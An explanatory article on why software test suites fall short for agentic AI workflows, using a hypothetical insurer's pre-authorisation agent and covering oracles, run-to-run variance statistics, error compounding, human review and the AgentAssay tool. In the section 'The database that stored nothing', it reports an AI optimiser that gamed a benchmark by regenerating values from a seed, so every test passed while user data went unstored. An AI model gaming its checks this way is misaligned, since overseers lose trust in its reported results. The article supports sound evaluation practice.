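# Testing agentic AI workflows: why software test suites fall short, and the case for reviewing agents' work like human work

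## What software tests check, and what an agentic workflow is

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its behavior with the intended behavior. Developers collect these tests in a suite that can run automatically whenever the code changes. An agentic workflow is a task with several dependent steps in which a language model makes at least some of the decisions, acts through other software and builds on its own earlier results. People who use such workflows have to decide how much they can conclude from a passing test suite and what other checks the work needs.

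A hypothetical health insurer uses a 12-step workflow to handle pre-authorisation requests, in which a clinic asks before a treatment whether the insurer will pay for it. The workflow reads the clinic's file, looks up the patient's coverage, judges whether the treatment is medically necessary, drafts a decision and sends it. Ordinary code carries out some of the steps, and a language model carries out the rest.

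### How a conventional test works

Firesmith and Binder (2016), in *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World*, divide a test into four steps. The tester sets up a known starting state, supplies a known input, compares the actual output with the expected output, and compares the final state with the expected state. For the insurer's coverage lookup, a developer might load a small database holding one policy, which covers back scans up to and including 30 June. The developer then asks about a scan on 1 June and checks that the answer is "covered" and that the lookup has not altered the policy record. Firesmith and Binder add that many developers assume the same starting state and input always give the same result. That assumption is safe for a lookup in a database that doesn't change.

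A unit test checks one piece of a program on its own, such as the function that turns "3 April 2026" into the format the database uses. An integration test checks whether pieces work together. The date function and the lookup may each be correct but fail together because one writes the day first and the other reads the month first. A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change, to check that the change hasn't broken something that used to work. *SWEBOK v4*, a reference guide to software engineering, also lists acceptance testing, in which the people who will use the system try it on the tasks they need it for.

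Every test needs a way to determine whether the program passed, which testers call an oracle. An oracle can be an expected value, a rule, an older version of the program or a person. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test as a sequence of things done to the program and things observed in response, and an oracle as a partial function from such sequences to true or false. For a program that squares its input, the oracle returns true for an input *i* and output *o* exactly when *o* = *i*². "Partial" means that the function returns neither true nor false for some sequences, and *SWEBOK v4* classes the output of a test with no such result as inconclusive.

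Barr and colleagues then imagine an oracle *G* that is always right. *D* is sound if *G* accepts everything *D* accepts (*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)), and complete if *D* accepts everything *G* accepts (*G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)). *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* warns of two mistakes, a miss, in which a faulty program passes, and a false alarm, in which a correct program fails. A sound oracle never misses, and a complete one never raises a false alarm. According to Barr and colleagues, no oracle can in general be both sound and complete, and human judgement is the last resort where no automatic oracle is adequate.

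Code coverage measures the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) stress on Google's testing blog that it shows only that a test executed those lines, not that anyone tested them correctly. Suppose the insurer's lookup returns "covered" if the treatment date is earlier than the policy's end date, and "not covered" otherwise. For a policy that ends on 30 June, tests with treatment dates of 1 June and 1 July both pass, and together they run both branches, so coverage is 100%. But the lookup wrongly returns "not covered" for a scan on 30 June, when the policy is still in force.

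Even for ordinary programs, a passing test suite is limited evidence that the code is correct. *SWEBOK v4* explains that nobody can test every case, and repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none.

### The agent, its harness and its trace

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it lets it choose and carry out actions, in a loop, until it reaches a goal. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool,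 the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

Hundreds of tool calls can precede that message. Each one lengthens the prompt, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so when the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. In an insurance workflow built the same way, a model judging necessity late in a run might have only a condensed version of the clinic's file.

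The program surrounding the model is the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context window; and controls such as limits and verification. All four must operate during the task, which distinguishes the agent's harness from an evaluation harness, which scores the work afterwards. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, find no settled definition in the literature and divide the harness into eight components. They separate the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically reach, from the permission rules, which determine what it may do without asking. Even if the insurer's sandbox confined the agent completely to the claims system, the agent could still send a refusal that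 a doctor should have seen first.

How well an agent performs depends on both its model and its harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 mobile software tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. These numbers are small, and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. The same paper gives a firmer result from 169 coding tasks. With the model held fixed, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

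A run is one execution of a workflow from start to finish, and its trace is the stored record of its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results, in order. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how traces are usually structured: each request gets an identifier, and each action taken to fulfil it is recorded with a name, start and end times and details. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues open a new trace for every exchange with the user and link the traces of one conversation, but a single trace can cover a whole workflow that runs without interruption. The trace is different from the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent's last message says a flight has been booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

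Workflows also differ in what decides the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates systems in which the model and its tools follow "predefined code paths" from those in which the model directs its own process. Fixed systems are more predictable, while self-directed ones suit problems whose steps nobody can list in advance, though they cost more and leave more room for errors to compound. Anthropic reserves the word "workflow" for the fixed kind, but "agentic workflow" in the wider sense covers both, as long as an agent makes some of the decisions. The insurer's system combines the two. Code sets most of the order, but between steps 7 and 9 the agent chooses what to do next. It can reopen the file, search it again, write to the clinic and wait, or go straight to a judgement.

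### What a test can settle in the insurer's workflow

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of system into an outer shell of ordinary code, a middle layer that composes prompts, and the model itself. Established testing methods work unchanged on the shell, including unit tests for tasks such as parsing formats and extracting fields. The invented workflow divides roughly as follows.

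| Step | Carried out by | What an ordinary test can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the clinic's file | Code | Supported formats open; a damaged file raises an error |
| 2. Extract policy number, procedure code and dates from the request form | Code | Sample forms yield the right fields |
| 3. Convert dates to one format | Code | Each sample date gives one correct value |
| 4. Look up the policy | Code | A known number returns the right record |
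| 5. Check that the policy covers the procedure on the treatment date | Code | Correct answers before, on and after the end date |
| 6. Fetch the clinical criteria | Code | The procedure code brings up the current version |
| 7. Find the passages that bear on each criterion | Agent | Only whether it finds passages that a tester has marked beforehand |
| 8. Decide whether to ask for more documents | Agent | Only plain cases, such as a missing page |
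| 9. Judge medical necessity | Agent | Only clear-cut cases |
| 10. Draft the decision and its reasons | Agent | Names, dates and compulsory wording, but not the soundness of the reasons |
| 11. Check the letter's compulsory fields | Code | An incomplete letter goes no further |
| 12. Send the letter and record the decision | Code | One letter leaves, and the record matches it |

Step 9 is hard to test because experienced reviewers can disagree about the correct decision. Suppose the criteria for a back scan require six weeks of physiotherapy without improvement, and the clinic's letter, dated 14 April, reports physiotherapy "since early March". The treatment meets the six-week requirement only if it started on or before 3 March. One experienced reviewer would approve the scan because six weeks will have passed by the time it takes place. Another would want the physiotherapist's notes. A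 developer can write tests for a patient who has had no treatment and for one with three months of documented sessions. For the file in between, a test has no oracle unless the insurer appoints a person to act as one.

The same letter makes step 8 hard, since asking for more documents is one of the defensible answers. Developers can still test the code around the decision. Kohl and colleagues replace the model with a mock, which returns a prewritten reply. With a mock that always asks for the physiotherapist's notes, a test can confirm that the harness writes to the clinic, pauses the run and holds back the decision letter, but it can't show whether the real model would have asked for the notes.

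To test the real model, developers write evaluations, or evals, in which the agent works through prepared tasks and a grader scores the result. The grader may be code, a person, or a second language model, called an LLM judge. One sample check in Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* is whether an agent asks a clarifying question instead of guessing when a request is underspecified. The insurer could remove a page from a file and see whether the agent notices, repeating the trial several times because the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

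Evals extend testing well into steps 7 to 10, but they require an answer key. Anthropic advises using tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This is sensible, because an ambiguous task only adds noise to the score. But it also excludes the "early March" letter and every other file on which the insurer's own reviewers would disagree.

### How an office checks a person in the same job

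An insurer that hires a human examiner may well begin by testing them on old files with known decisions, but few insurers would rely on that alone. For the first months, a senior colleague signs off on every refusal before it goes out. Later, a quality team reads perhaps twenty finished files a month against the procedure manual, checking which documents the examiner opened as well as what they decided. A supervisor is available throughout and steps in if the examiner starts approving every request in ten seconds.

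All three habits have counterparts for agents. In staged human review, a person reviews the work at set points before it continues or takes effect. Anthropic, for example, describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints. A process audit compares the traces of finished runs, usually a sample, with the procedure the agent should have followed. An action monitor automatically checks the agent's actions as they happen and can issue a warning, request a person's input or stop the run.

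Checking the procedure matters because an agent can reach the right answer through bad work. If the agent approves the back scan without opening the physiotherapist's notes, and the notes happen to support approval, an outcome check will pass because it covers only the final result. A process check, which covers the steps, would reveal that the agent never opened the notes. An agent that works this way will sooner or later approve a scan it should have refused.

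Evidence can test two claims about such workflows. The first is that their failures in production, meaning live use on real cases, are often not architectural. Architecture is how the parts are arranged, including how many agents there are, which part calls which, and where information is kept. If the insurer's system sends the letter before the coverage check has finished, that is an architectural failure. Omitting from the instructions for step 9 that the physiotherapy must be recent is not, because each part still works in its proper order. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of one company's system, offers some support for the claim. It reports that prompts easily went wrong "despite the correctness of all the underlying pieces", though this is one team's experience. Because the harness has large effects, the surrounding code is also a likely source of failures, but changing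 the harness, for example by describing a tool more clearly, doesn't necessarily change the architecture.

The other claim is that long workflows need the kind of review organisations give to people's work. *One year of agentic AI*, by the consultancy McKinsey, quotes a business leader who says bringing in agents is "more like hiring a new employee versus deploying software". This is an opinion, with no measurement to support it. Supporting the claim would require evidence that sign-off, sampling and supervision catch errors that tests and evals miss, without a person redoing every file.

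## Theory: why passing tests says less about an agent than about a program

When the insurer's coverage lookup gives the right answer for a scan on 1 June, a developer can expect the same answer tomorrow, and can read the code to see which other dates it will treat the same way. A correct result from an agentic workflow is weaker evidence of how it will behave next time, for five reasons. Its outputs vary, many of its tasks have no agreed answer, it can take a huge number of paths, early errors carry over into later steps, and the model or its surroundings can change while the code stays the same. Ordinary software has all of these problems to some extent, which is why much of the dispute is about how far agents differ from it.

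### Variation between runs

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same file can lead to an approval in one run and a request for more documents in the next. A single pass is therefore only one sample of how the agent handles that file. If the true failure rate is *f* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. An agent with a failure rate of 9.5% would still pass 30 times out of 30 about one time in twenty. So 30 clean runs rule out failure rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence, but they don't rule out lower ones. An insurer with 1,000 requests a week could have an agent that passed all 30 runs and still makes 95 wrong decisions a week. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 runs without a failure. The same limits apply when an auditor samples finished runs.

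Comparing two versions takes more runs, because both pass rates are uncertain. Suppose a new prompt lowers the true pass rate from 93% to 85%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing (the test's power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting both directions. The standard formula gives the number of runs per version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.93 × 0.07 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.08² ≈ 236

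That is about 240 runs of each version. Halving the size of the drop roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, and detecting a drop from 93% to 91% takes about 2,900 runs per version.

These figures are optimistic if the runs are not independent. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, warns that repeated queries to one model give an effective sample smaller than the number of queries. Thirty runs on one file are also weak evidence about the next file. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed statistical models that deal with this and tried them on 22 language models. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the proposal separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. The insurer needs the general accuracy, so it would learn more from one run on each of 240 files than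 from 24 runs on each of ten.

This problem is older than language models. If two ordinary programs update the same patient's record at the same moment, the later write can erase the earlier one. Whether this happens depends on timing, so a test may pass a thousand times and then fail. Firesmith and Binder describe such bugs as rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce, and trace them to multicore processors, networks, sensors and other systems. They recommend, among other things, very large numbers of simulated runs and statistical analysis wherever the desired behaviour is itself random.

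Randomness is still harder to remove from a model than from a program, and repeated runs can cost more. Developers can often remove a timing bug by making one program wait for the other, but they can't reliably do the equivalent with a model. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* that answers can differ even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove the randomness. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Simple runs are far cheaper, and the 7,605 in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 in total.

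### Tasks without an oracle

More runs help only if there is a way to tell a good run from a bad one. As the "early March" letter showed, experienced reviewers can disagree about the same file. Even when they agree on the decision, many different letters could express it acceptably. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued", and add that what counts as acceptable can depend on who will read the answer. An oracle for step 10 has to accept many different letters and still reject any that give a wrong reason.

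Dobslaw and colleagues propose using an atomic oracle to judge each run and an aggregated oracle to combine the verdicts from many runs of the same case. The rule for combining them depends on the requirement. If every refusal letter must explain the right to appeal, one letter that omits the explanation should fail the whole test. If the letters should be easy for patients to follow, a large majority of passing runs may be enough. When the paper appeared in 2025, three popular open-source testing tools treated each repeated run as a separate result and had no way to combine the results.

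Averaging over more test cases doesn't correct errors in how each case is graded. Suppose 90% of the letters are sound, and an LLM judge grades 10% of sound letters as unsound and 10% of unsound letters as sound. The measured pass rate will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the insurer tested ten times as many letters, its estimate would be more precise but would still center on 82% instead of 90%.

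This problem also arose with older software. Firesmith and Binder list missing oracles, unverifiable requirements and partly correct results among the problems of testing in general. They add that the success criterion may be a set of outcomes and that an oracle can grow as complex as the system it checks. They recommend testing whether the final state meets general goals and ignoring differences along the way that don't matter. That works for step 12, where one letter must go out and the record must match it. For step 9, the general goal would be "the decision is medically right", and checking that takes the same judgement as making the decision.

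### The number of paths

Between steps 7 and 9, the insurer's agent can reopen the file, search it again or write to the clinic. If it takes ten such actions, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences, before counting differences in what it searches for and writes, so no test suite will cover them all.

Developers routinely ship programs with 16 independent yes/no branches without testing all 65,536 paths. They can test combinations of a few choices instead, as Firesmith and Binder recommend. With ten choices of three options each, fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of options from any two choices. Developers can also test a random sample of real files. If 30 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, however many paths exist, because paths tend to appear in the sample in proportion to their use. The sample will probably miss a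 rare path that leads to a serious failure.

Those rare paths are harder to reach in an agent. In an ordinary program, the tester sets the inputs that force each path. An agent chooses its own path, so the tester can only supply a file that makes a given path likely. A mock model can force the path, but only by replacing the agent's choice.

Testers also have difficulty knowing how much of an agent's possible behavior a suite has covered. Huo and colleagues find no accepted measure of adequacy for agent tests, and report that practitioners use project-specific substitutes such as edge cases, samples of traces and tolerable failure rates. Bhardwaj borrows a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from how many they have seen only once or twice. If *d* is the number of distinct paths observed, *f*₁ the number seen once and *f*₂ the number seen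 twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). Suppose 50 runs of the insurer's workflow follow 12 distinct paths, six of them once and three of them twice. The estimated total is 12 + 36/6 = 18, so the runs have covered about two thirds of the estimated paths. This helps testers decide whether to keep sampling similar files, but it can't account for the new paths an agent might take when given an unfamiliar kind of file.

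### Errors that carry over

Suppose a workflow has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, and any wrong step spoils the result. The chance of a fully correct run is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. This calculation leaves out error correction, though people often cite it as proof that long workflows can't be reliable. If the agent notices and corrects 80% of its errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and the chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 0.82.

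Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, so an error at step 7 doesn't change the chance of an error at step 9. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats this as a useful null model, not an established law. Dependence can work in the agent's favour. Suppose 5% of files are unreadable scans on which every step fails, and every step succeeds on the rest. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, but so do whole runs.

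It can also work against the agent, because an early mistake stays in the material that later steps use. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents reuse a wrong table, identifier or hypothesis as if it were correct and arrive at a result that is internally consistent but wrong. In the insurer's case, the agent might wrongly record "six weeks of physiotherapy completed" at step 7, based on the early March letter. Relying on that entry, it would see no need for more documents at step 8, approve at step 9 and write a well-argued letter at step 10.

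*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the simple multiplication with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, and a contaminated one either recovers with probability *r* or fails outright with probability *b*. The paper illustrates the model with *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05. Working those values through for 100 steps gives the following results:

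| Chance of recovery per step (*r*) | Run has not failed after 100 steps | Run is clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 73% |

The rate of new errors is the same in every row. A fairly good workflow differs from a poor one in how soon the agent, or something around it, detects the contamination. The gap between the two right-hand columns also matters for testing because it represents runs that reach the end without breaking down but carry an uncorrected error.

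So the argument depends on whether an 80% repair rate is realistic, which varies with the kind of error. In a simulated survival world, *ASIWorld* (2026) found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but struggled when no error signal prompted them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes from three domains that long runs fail because agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, rather than because they make mistakes more often. High repair rates are therefore plausible when a database call returns an error message, but doubtful when an agent misreads a date and nothing signals the mistake.

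This limits what tests of single steps can show. An eval of step 9 normally starts from a correct summary of the file, whereas in production step 9 starts from whatever step 7 produced. Long chains of ordinary functions have the same weakness and the same remedy, which is to add a check in the middle. Code could recompute the length of treatment from the dates in the file, or a person could confirm them before the judgement.

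### Changes outside the code

Regression suites usually run when someone changes the code, but the insurer's workflow can get worse even when nobody does. The company that hosts the model may replace it, the medical criteria that step 6 fetches may change, or clinics may start sending letters in a new style. Earlier test results are then no longer reliable evidence of how the workflow performs.

Bhardwaj opens with a ticket-routing agent whose accuracy falls from 93% to 71% after a provider silently updates the model, and calls the scenario a daily reality without giving a documented case. By the formula above, about 44 runs per version would be enough to detect a drop that large. That is few runs, but it is hard to know when to do them if the provider doesn't announce the update.

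Conventional programs can also stop working when their environment changes. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it too little memory. They recommend writing down the assumptions behind a test, giving them version numbers and monitoring whether they still hold. Developers can rerun their test suites on a schedule and, where the provider allows it, keep the model at one version, but the tools, rules and incoming files can still change. An agent depends on more things outside its developers' control than a conventional program does.

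### The database that stored nothing

So far the difficulty has been in generalising from sound tests. Krentsel and colleagues describe a case in which the tests themselves were inadequate. An AI system had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The benchmark generated its values from a seed, a starting number from which a fixed procedure produces a series. The optimised program kept the seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark requested it. Throughput rose about sixfold and every correctness test passed, but the database no longer stored the values that its users supplied.

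The paper explains this with six symbols. *P* is the program, *R* the written requirements, *M* the model of the environment (a description of the conditions of use, not a language model) and *E* the evaluator, here the test suite. Development ends when *E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass. But the people who ordered the program want it to fulfill their intent, *I*, and will use it in the real world, *W*. The difference between *I* and *R* is the requirement gap, and the difference between *W* and *M* is the model gap.

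The key-value store had both gaps. Nobody had written down that the database must keep arbitrary values, because nobody imagined having to. The benchmark also used predictable values, which real users do not. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this trick, but the requirement to store data would still have been missing from *R*. A third gap, the evaluation gap, arises when *E* accepts a program that breaks the written requirements under the modelled conditions. A formal proof can close that gap, but it can't show that the requirements or the conditions were right.

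Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that the requirement gap and the model gap are closed. The requirement gap persists because people judge a concrete case more easily than they state the rule behind it, and they form some preferences only when the case arrives. A company may realise that large refunds need approval only after an agent pays out its first four-figure one. The model gap persists because any fuller description of the world is still a description, and reasoning within it can't reveal what it omits. Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions for bounded problems. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, one can state the requirement exactly and list every input, as long as its speed and temperature don't matter.

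The framework concerns software that agents write, so applying it to the insurer takes an extra step. For the insurer, *P* is the agent with its harness, *R* is the instructions and scoring rules, and *M* is the test files and simulated clinics. The instructions for step 9 might omit that physiotherapy must be recent, which would be a requirement gap. The test files might all contain neatly typed letters when many clinics fax handwritten ones, which would be a model gap. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a device that patients will use at home, which trained nurses alone can't adequately test. The insurer's case fits the framework less well in one respect. The optimiser of the database received a score after each attempt and could search for whatever raised it. The insurer's agent gets no score while it handles a file, although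 its developers can create the same pressure by rewriting the prompt until the suite passes.

Better tests can narrow both gaps. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), where the database case first appeared, added an adversarial auditor that looks for ways to break each new program. The resulting databases passed both the ordinary tests and the auditor's additional ones, and were faster than the best existing system in all 18 configurations. But Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who work from the same incomplete requirements can miss the same problems. Adding more of these reviewers provides no new evidence about what people want. That evidence has to come from the people concerned and from real use. This argument for human review is theoretical and doesn't show how well such review works in practice.

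### Methods that don't need one expected answer

Software engineers already have several ways to test programs whose exact output they can't predict. Huo and colleagues name property-based and metamorphic testing as useful foundations for testing agents, and call for tools that replay recorded runs.

In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates many inputs to look for violations. For the insurer, the rule might be that no approval goes out when step 5 has found that the treatment isn't covered. A generator could produce thousands of combinations of policy dates, procedures and clinic letters, including letters in which the clinic insists that the patient is covered. Checking this rule doesn't require judging medical necessity, so the test won't catch a medically absurd refusal.

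Metamorphic testing compares the outputs for two related inputs. Changing the order of the pages in a clinic's file should not change the decision, and adding a record of another physiotherapy session should not turn an approval into a refusal. A tester can check this without knowing the right decision for either file, but the check misses an agent that is wrong in the same way on both. With an agent, one mismatch also proves little. If the agent approves a borderline file in 70% of runs, two runs on the same file will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The tester has to find out whether reordering the pages raises that rate.

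Replay feeds the recorded model outputs and tool results of an earlier run back into the system. Suppose the insurer rewrites the code that pauses a request while the clinic looks for documents. The developer can replay last month's runs, in which the clinic replied after three days, and check that each request resumes with the right file attached. Because no model runs, the test is repeatable and takes little compute, but it can't show how a new model or prompt would behave. A developer can instead replay only the tool results and use a live model, but the recording has no result to return when the model makes a request that wasn't in the earlier run.

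A statistical regression test compares pass rates before and after a change. To test a new prompt for step 9, the insurer could run both versions on the same 240 files with agreed answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating the test's power in advance and pairing the results file by file. Suppose the old prompt passes on 223 files and the new one on 212. If the developer treats these as two separate samples, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time. If the developer instead pairs the results and finds that 15 files passed only with the old prompt and four only with the new one, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time. Pairing helps because easy and hard files affect both versions alike.

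### AgentAssay step by step

Bhardwaj combines many of these methods in AgentAssay, an open-source system for regression testing of agents. Its central procedure runs as follows.

1. The developer defines a scenario, consisting of an input, the properties its output should have and an evaluator that marks each run as a pass or a fail. The developer also sets a required pass rate, tolerable rates of false alarms and misses, and the smallest fall that matters.
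2. AgentAssay runs the scenario repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval around the observed pass rate.
3. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a required rate of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, 100 runs are inconclusive and 200 are just enough to pass.
4. For a new version, it compares the two pass rates. It reports a regression if the fall is statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest fall that matters.
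5. A release gate then deploys the new version, blocks it, or refers an inconclusive result to a person.

Checking after every run whether to stop testing can save money. A running score compares how well two possible pass rates, such as 90% and 80%, explain the results. Each pass changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118 and each failure by ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, testing stops with a "pass" at −2.25 and a "fail" at +2.89. An agent therefore passes if its first 20 runs all succeed and fails if its first five all fail. If the true rate is either 90% or 80%, this takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size.

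AgentAssay also reduces each trace to a fingerprint of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, whether it hit errors and what the run cost. A statistical test (Hotelling's *T*²) then compares the average fingerprints of two versions. If the insurer's agent stopped opening the physiotherapist's notes but kept approving the same files, its fingerprint would change even though its pass rate did not. A harmless change, such as shorter letters, can also alter the fingerprint, so someone still has to decide whether a difference between versions is a fault.

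Bhardwaj's guarantees assume that the runs are independent and share one fixed pass rate. The paper acknowledges that cached answers, rate limits and a model update in the middle of a test can violate these assumptions. The guarantees also cover only passing *according to the evaluator* on the chosen scenarios, so they can hold even when a wrong answer key or an unrealistic file distorts the result. One of the claimed guarantees is too strong. If the true fall in the pass rate exactly equals the smallest fall that matters, the observed fall will be smaller about half the time, and the rule in step 4 will then not report it. The developer should therefore set that minimum lower than the fall they want to catch. With 240 runs per version, the chance of catching a true fall from 93% to 85% is about 88% if the minimum is four percentage points and about 50% if it is eight.

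The experiments are a weak test of the method. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power where pass/fail testing had none, but every run in that comparison passed, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. Because every run passed, the sequential test also stopped as early as it could, so the reported 78% saving is close to a best case. The claim of 100% savings comes from analysing stored traces, but by Bhardwaj's own theorem a new version needs new runs. The trials were short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens (pieces of words) depending on the model, and experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. AgentAssay's statistics are mostly standard and useful, but how well it finds real faults in long workflows is still unknown.

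### Differences of kind and of degree

Agents differ from programs here mostly in degree. Concurrent software also varies from run to run, large programs have more paths than anyone can test, errors spread through ordinary pipelines, and dependencies change even when nobody touches the code that uses them. Gaps in requirements and models existed before computers. Agents make all of these problems worse, sometimes much worse, but the remedies are familiar: more runs, checks between steps, more realistic cases and scheduled retesting. How far a team takes them depends largely on its budget.

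Two differences between testing programs and testing agents look like differences of kind. The first is how many cases a single test can represent. A developer who reads the coverage lookup can see that every date before the policy's end takes the same branch, so one test can represent thousands of dates. If the agent judges nine weeks of physiotherapy correctly at step 9, that is decent evidence that it will judge ten weeks correctly, but no line of code makes the two cases equivalent. This difference separates programs that people write from systems that learn, so it applies to image classifiers as well as agents. Testers can still estimate how often a learned system fails by sampling, but they cannot tell which untested files it will fail on.

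The other is that an agent can carry out step 9 without anyone having written a rule for it. To program the step in ordinary code, somebody would first have to write down when a scan is medically necessary. The rule might be crude, but a tester could check the program against it, and a doctor could object to it. Where reviewers agree about a file, a tester can check the agent's answer against theirs instead, but where they disagree, running the agent more times won't supply the missing rule.

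## Experiments: repeated runs, long tasks and results that pass for the wrong reasons

There are theoretical reasons why one clean run of the insurer's workflow proves little, but experiments are needed to measure how much real agents vary and how often they pass despite doing bad work. Most of these experiments use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading, mostly in programming or customer service.

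### Counting repeated runs

Researchers summarise repeated runs with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all *k* succeed. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation, and pass^k to τ-bench (2024), a benchmark in which an agent handles refunds and bookings by talking to a simulated customer and changing a database. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a function and test them all, because only one has to work. It is less suitable when there is only one attempt, as for a clinic waiting for the insurer's letter.

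*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that pass^k for a task is the *k*-th power of its success rate only if the runs are independent. Suppose they are, and an agent succeeds in 80% of runs. If every file has the same 80% chance, the agent gets a file right eight times in a row with probability 0.8^8, or about 17%. If instead half the files always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, the average is still 80%, but pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6^8, or about 51%.

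Pass@8 is above 99.9% for both agents, so it can't distinguish them. The difference matters to the insurer because the first agent can fail on any file, and staff would have to check every file to catch its errors. The second agent's errors all fall in half the files. If staff can recognise those files in advance, perhaps because they contain handwritten letters, they need to check only those. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) formalises this distinction by treating variation between runs of one task and differences between tasks as separate sources of uncertainty.

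If *c* of *n* runs on a file passed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only passes. Raising *c*/*n* to the power *k* gives too high an estimate on average. For 16 passes in 20 runs and *k* = 8, the unbiased estimate is 12,870/125,970, or about 10%, while (16/20)^8 is about 17%. The tester then averages the unbiased estimates over all files.

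### How much agents varied in 2026

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating a car-insurance claim, using invented records. They ran each model 20 times on every task. A simulated customer reveals some facts only if the agent asks. After each run, a program checks the database, and the run fails if a required change is missing or an extra one is present.

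The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, since 0.665^20 is about 0.03%. So, like the second agent in the example above, it succeeded in every run on some tasks (nearly half) and averaged about 36% on the others.

Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. On the 78% it solved only some of the time, its success rate was about one half. The two models are 15 percentage points apart on the usual measure and 37 apart on pass^20. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between runs, though real customers are hardly more consistent.

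Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents have become more consistent over time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks. They measured consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five. Their overall reliability score also covers robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose slightly while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

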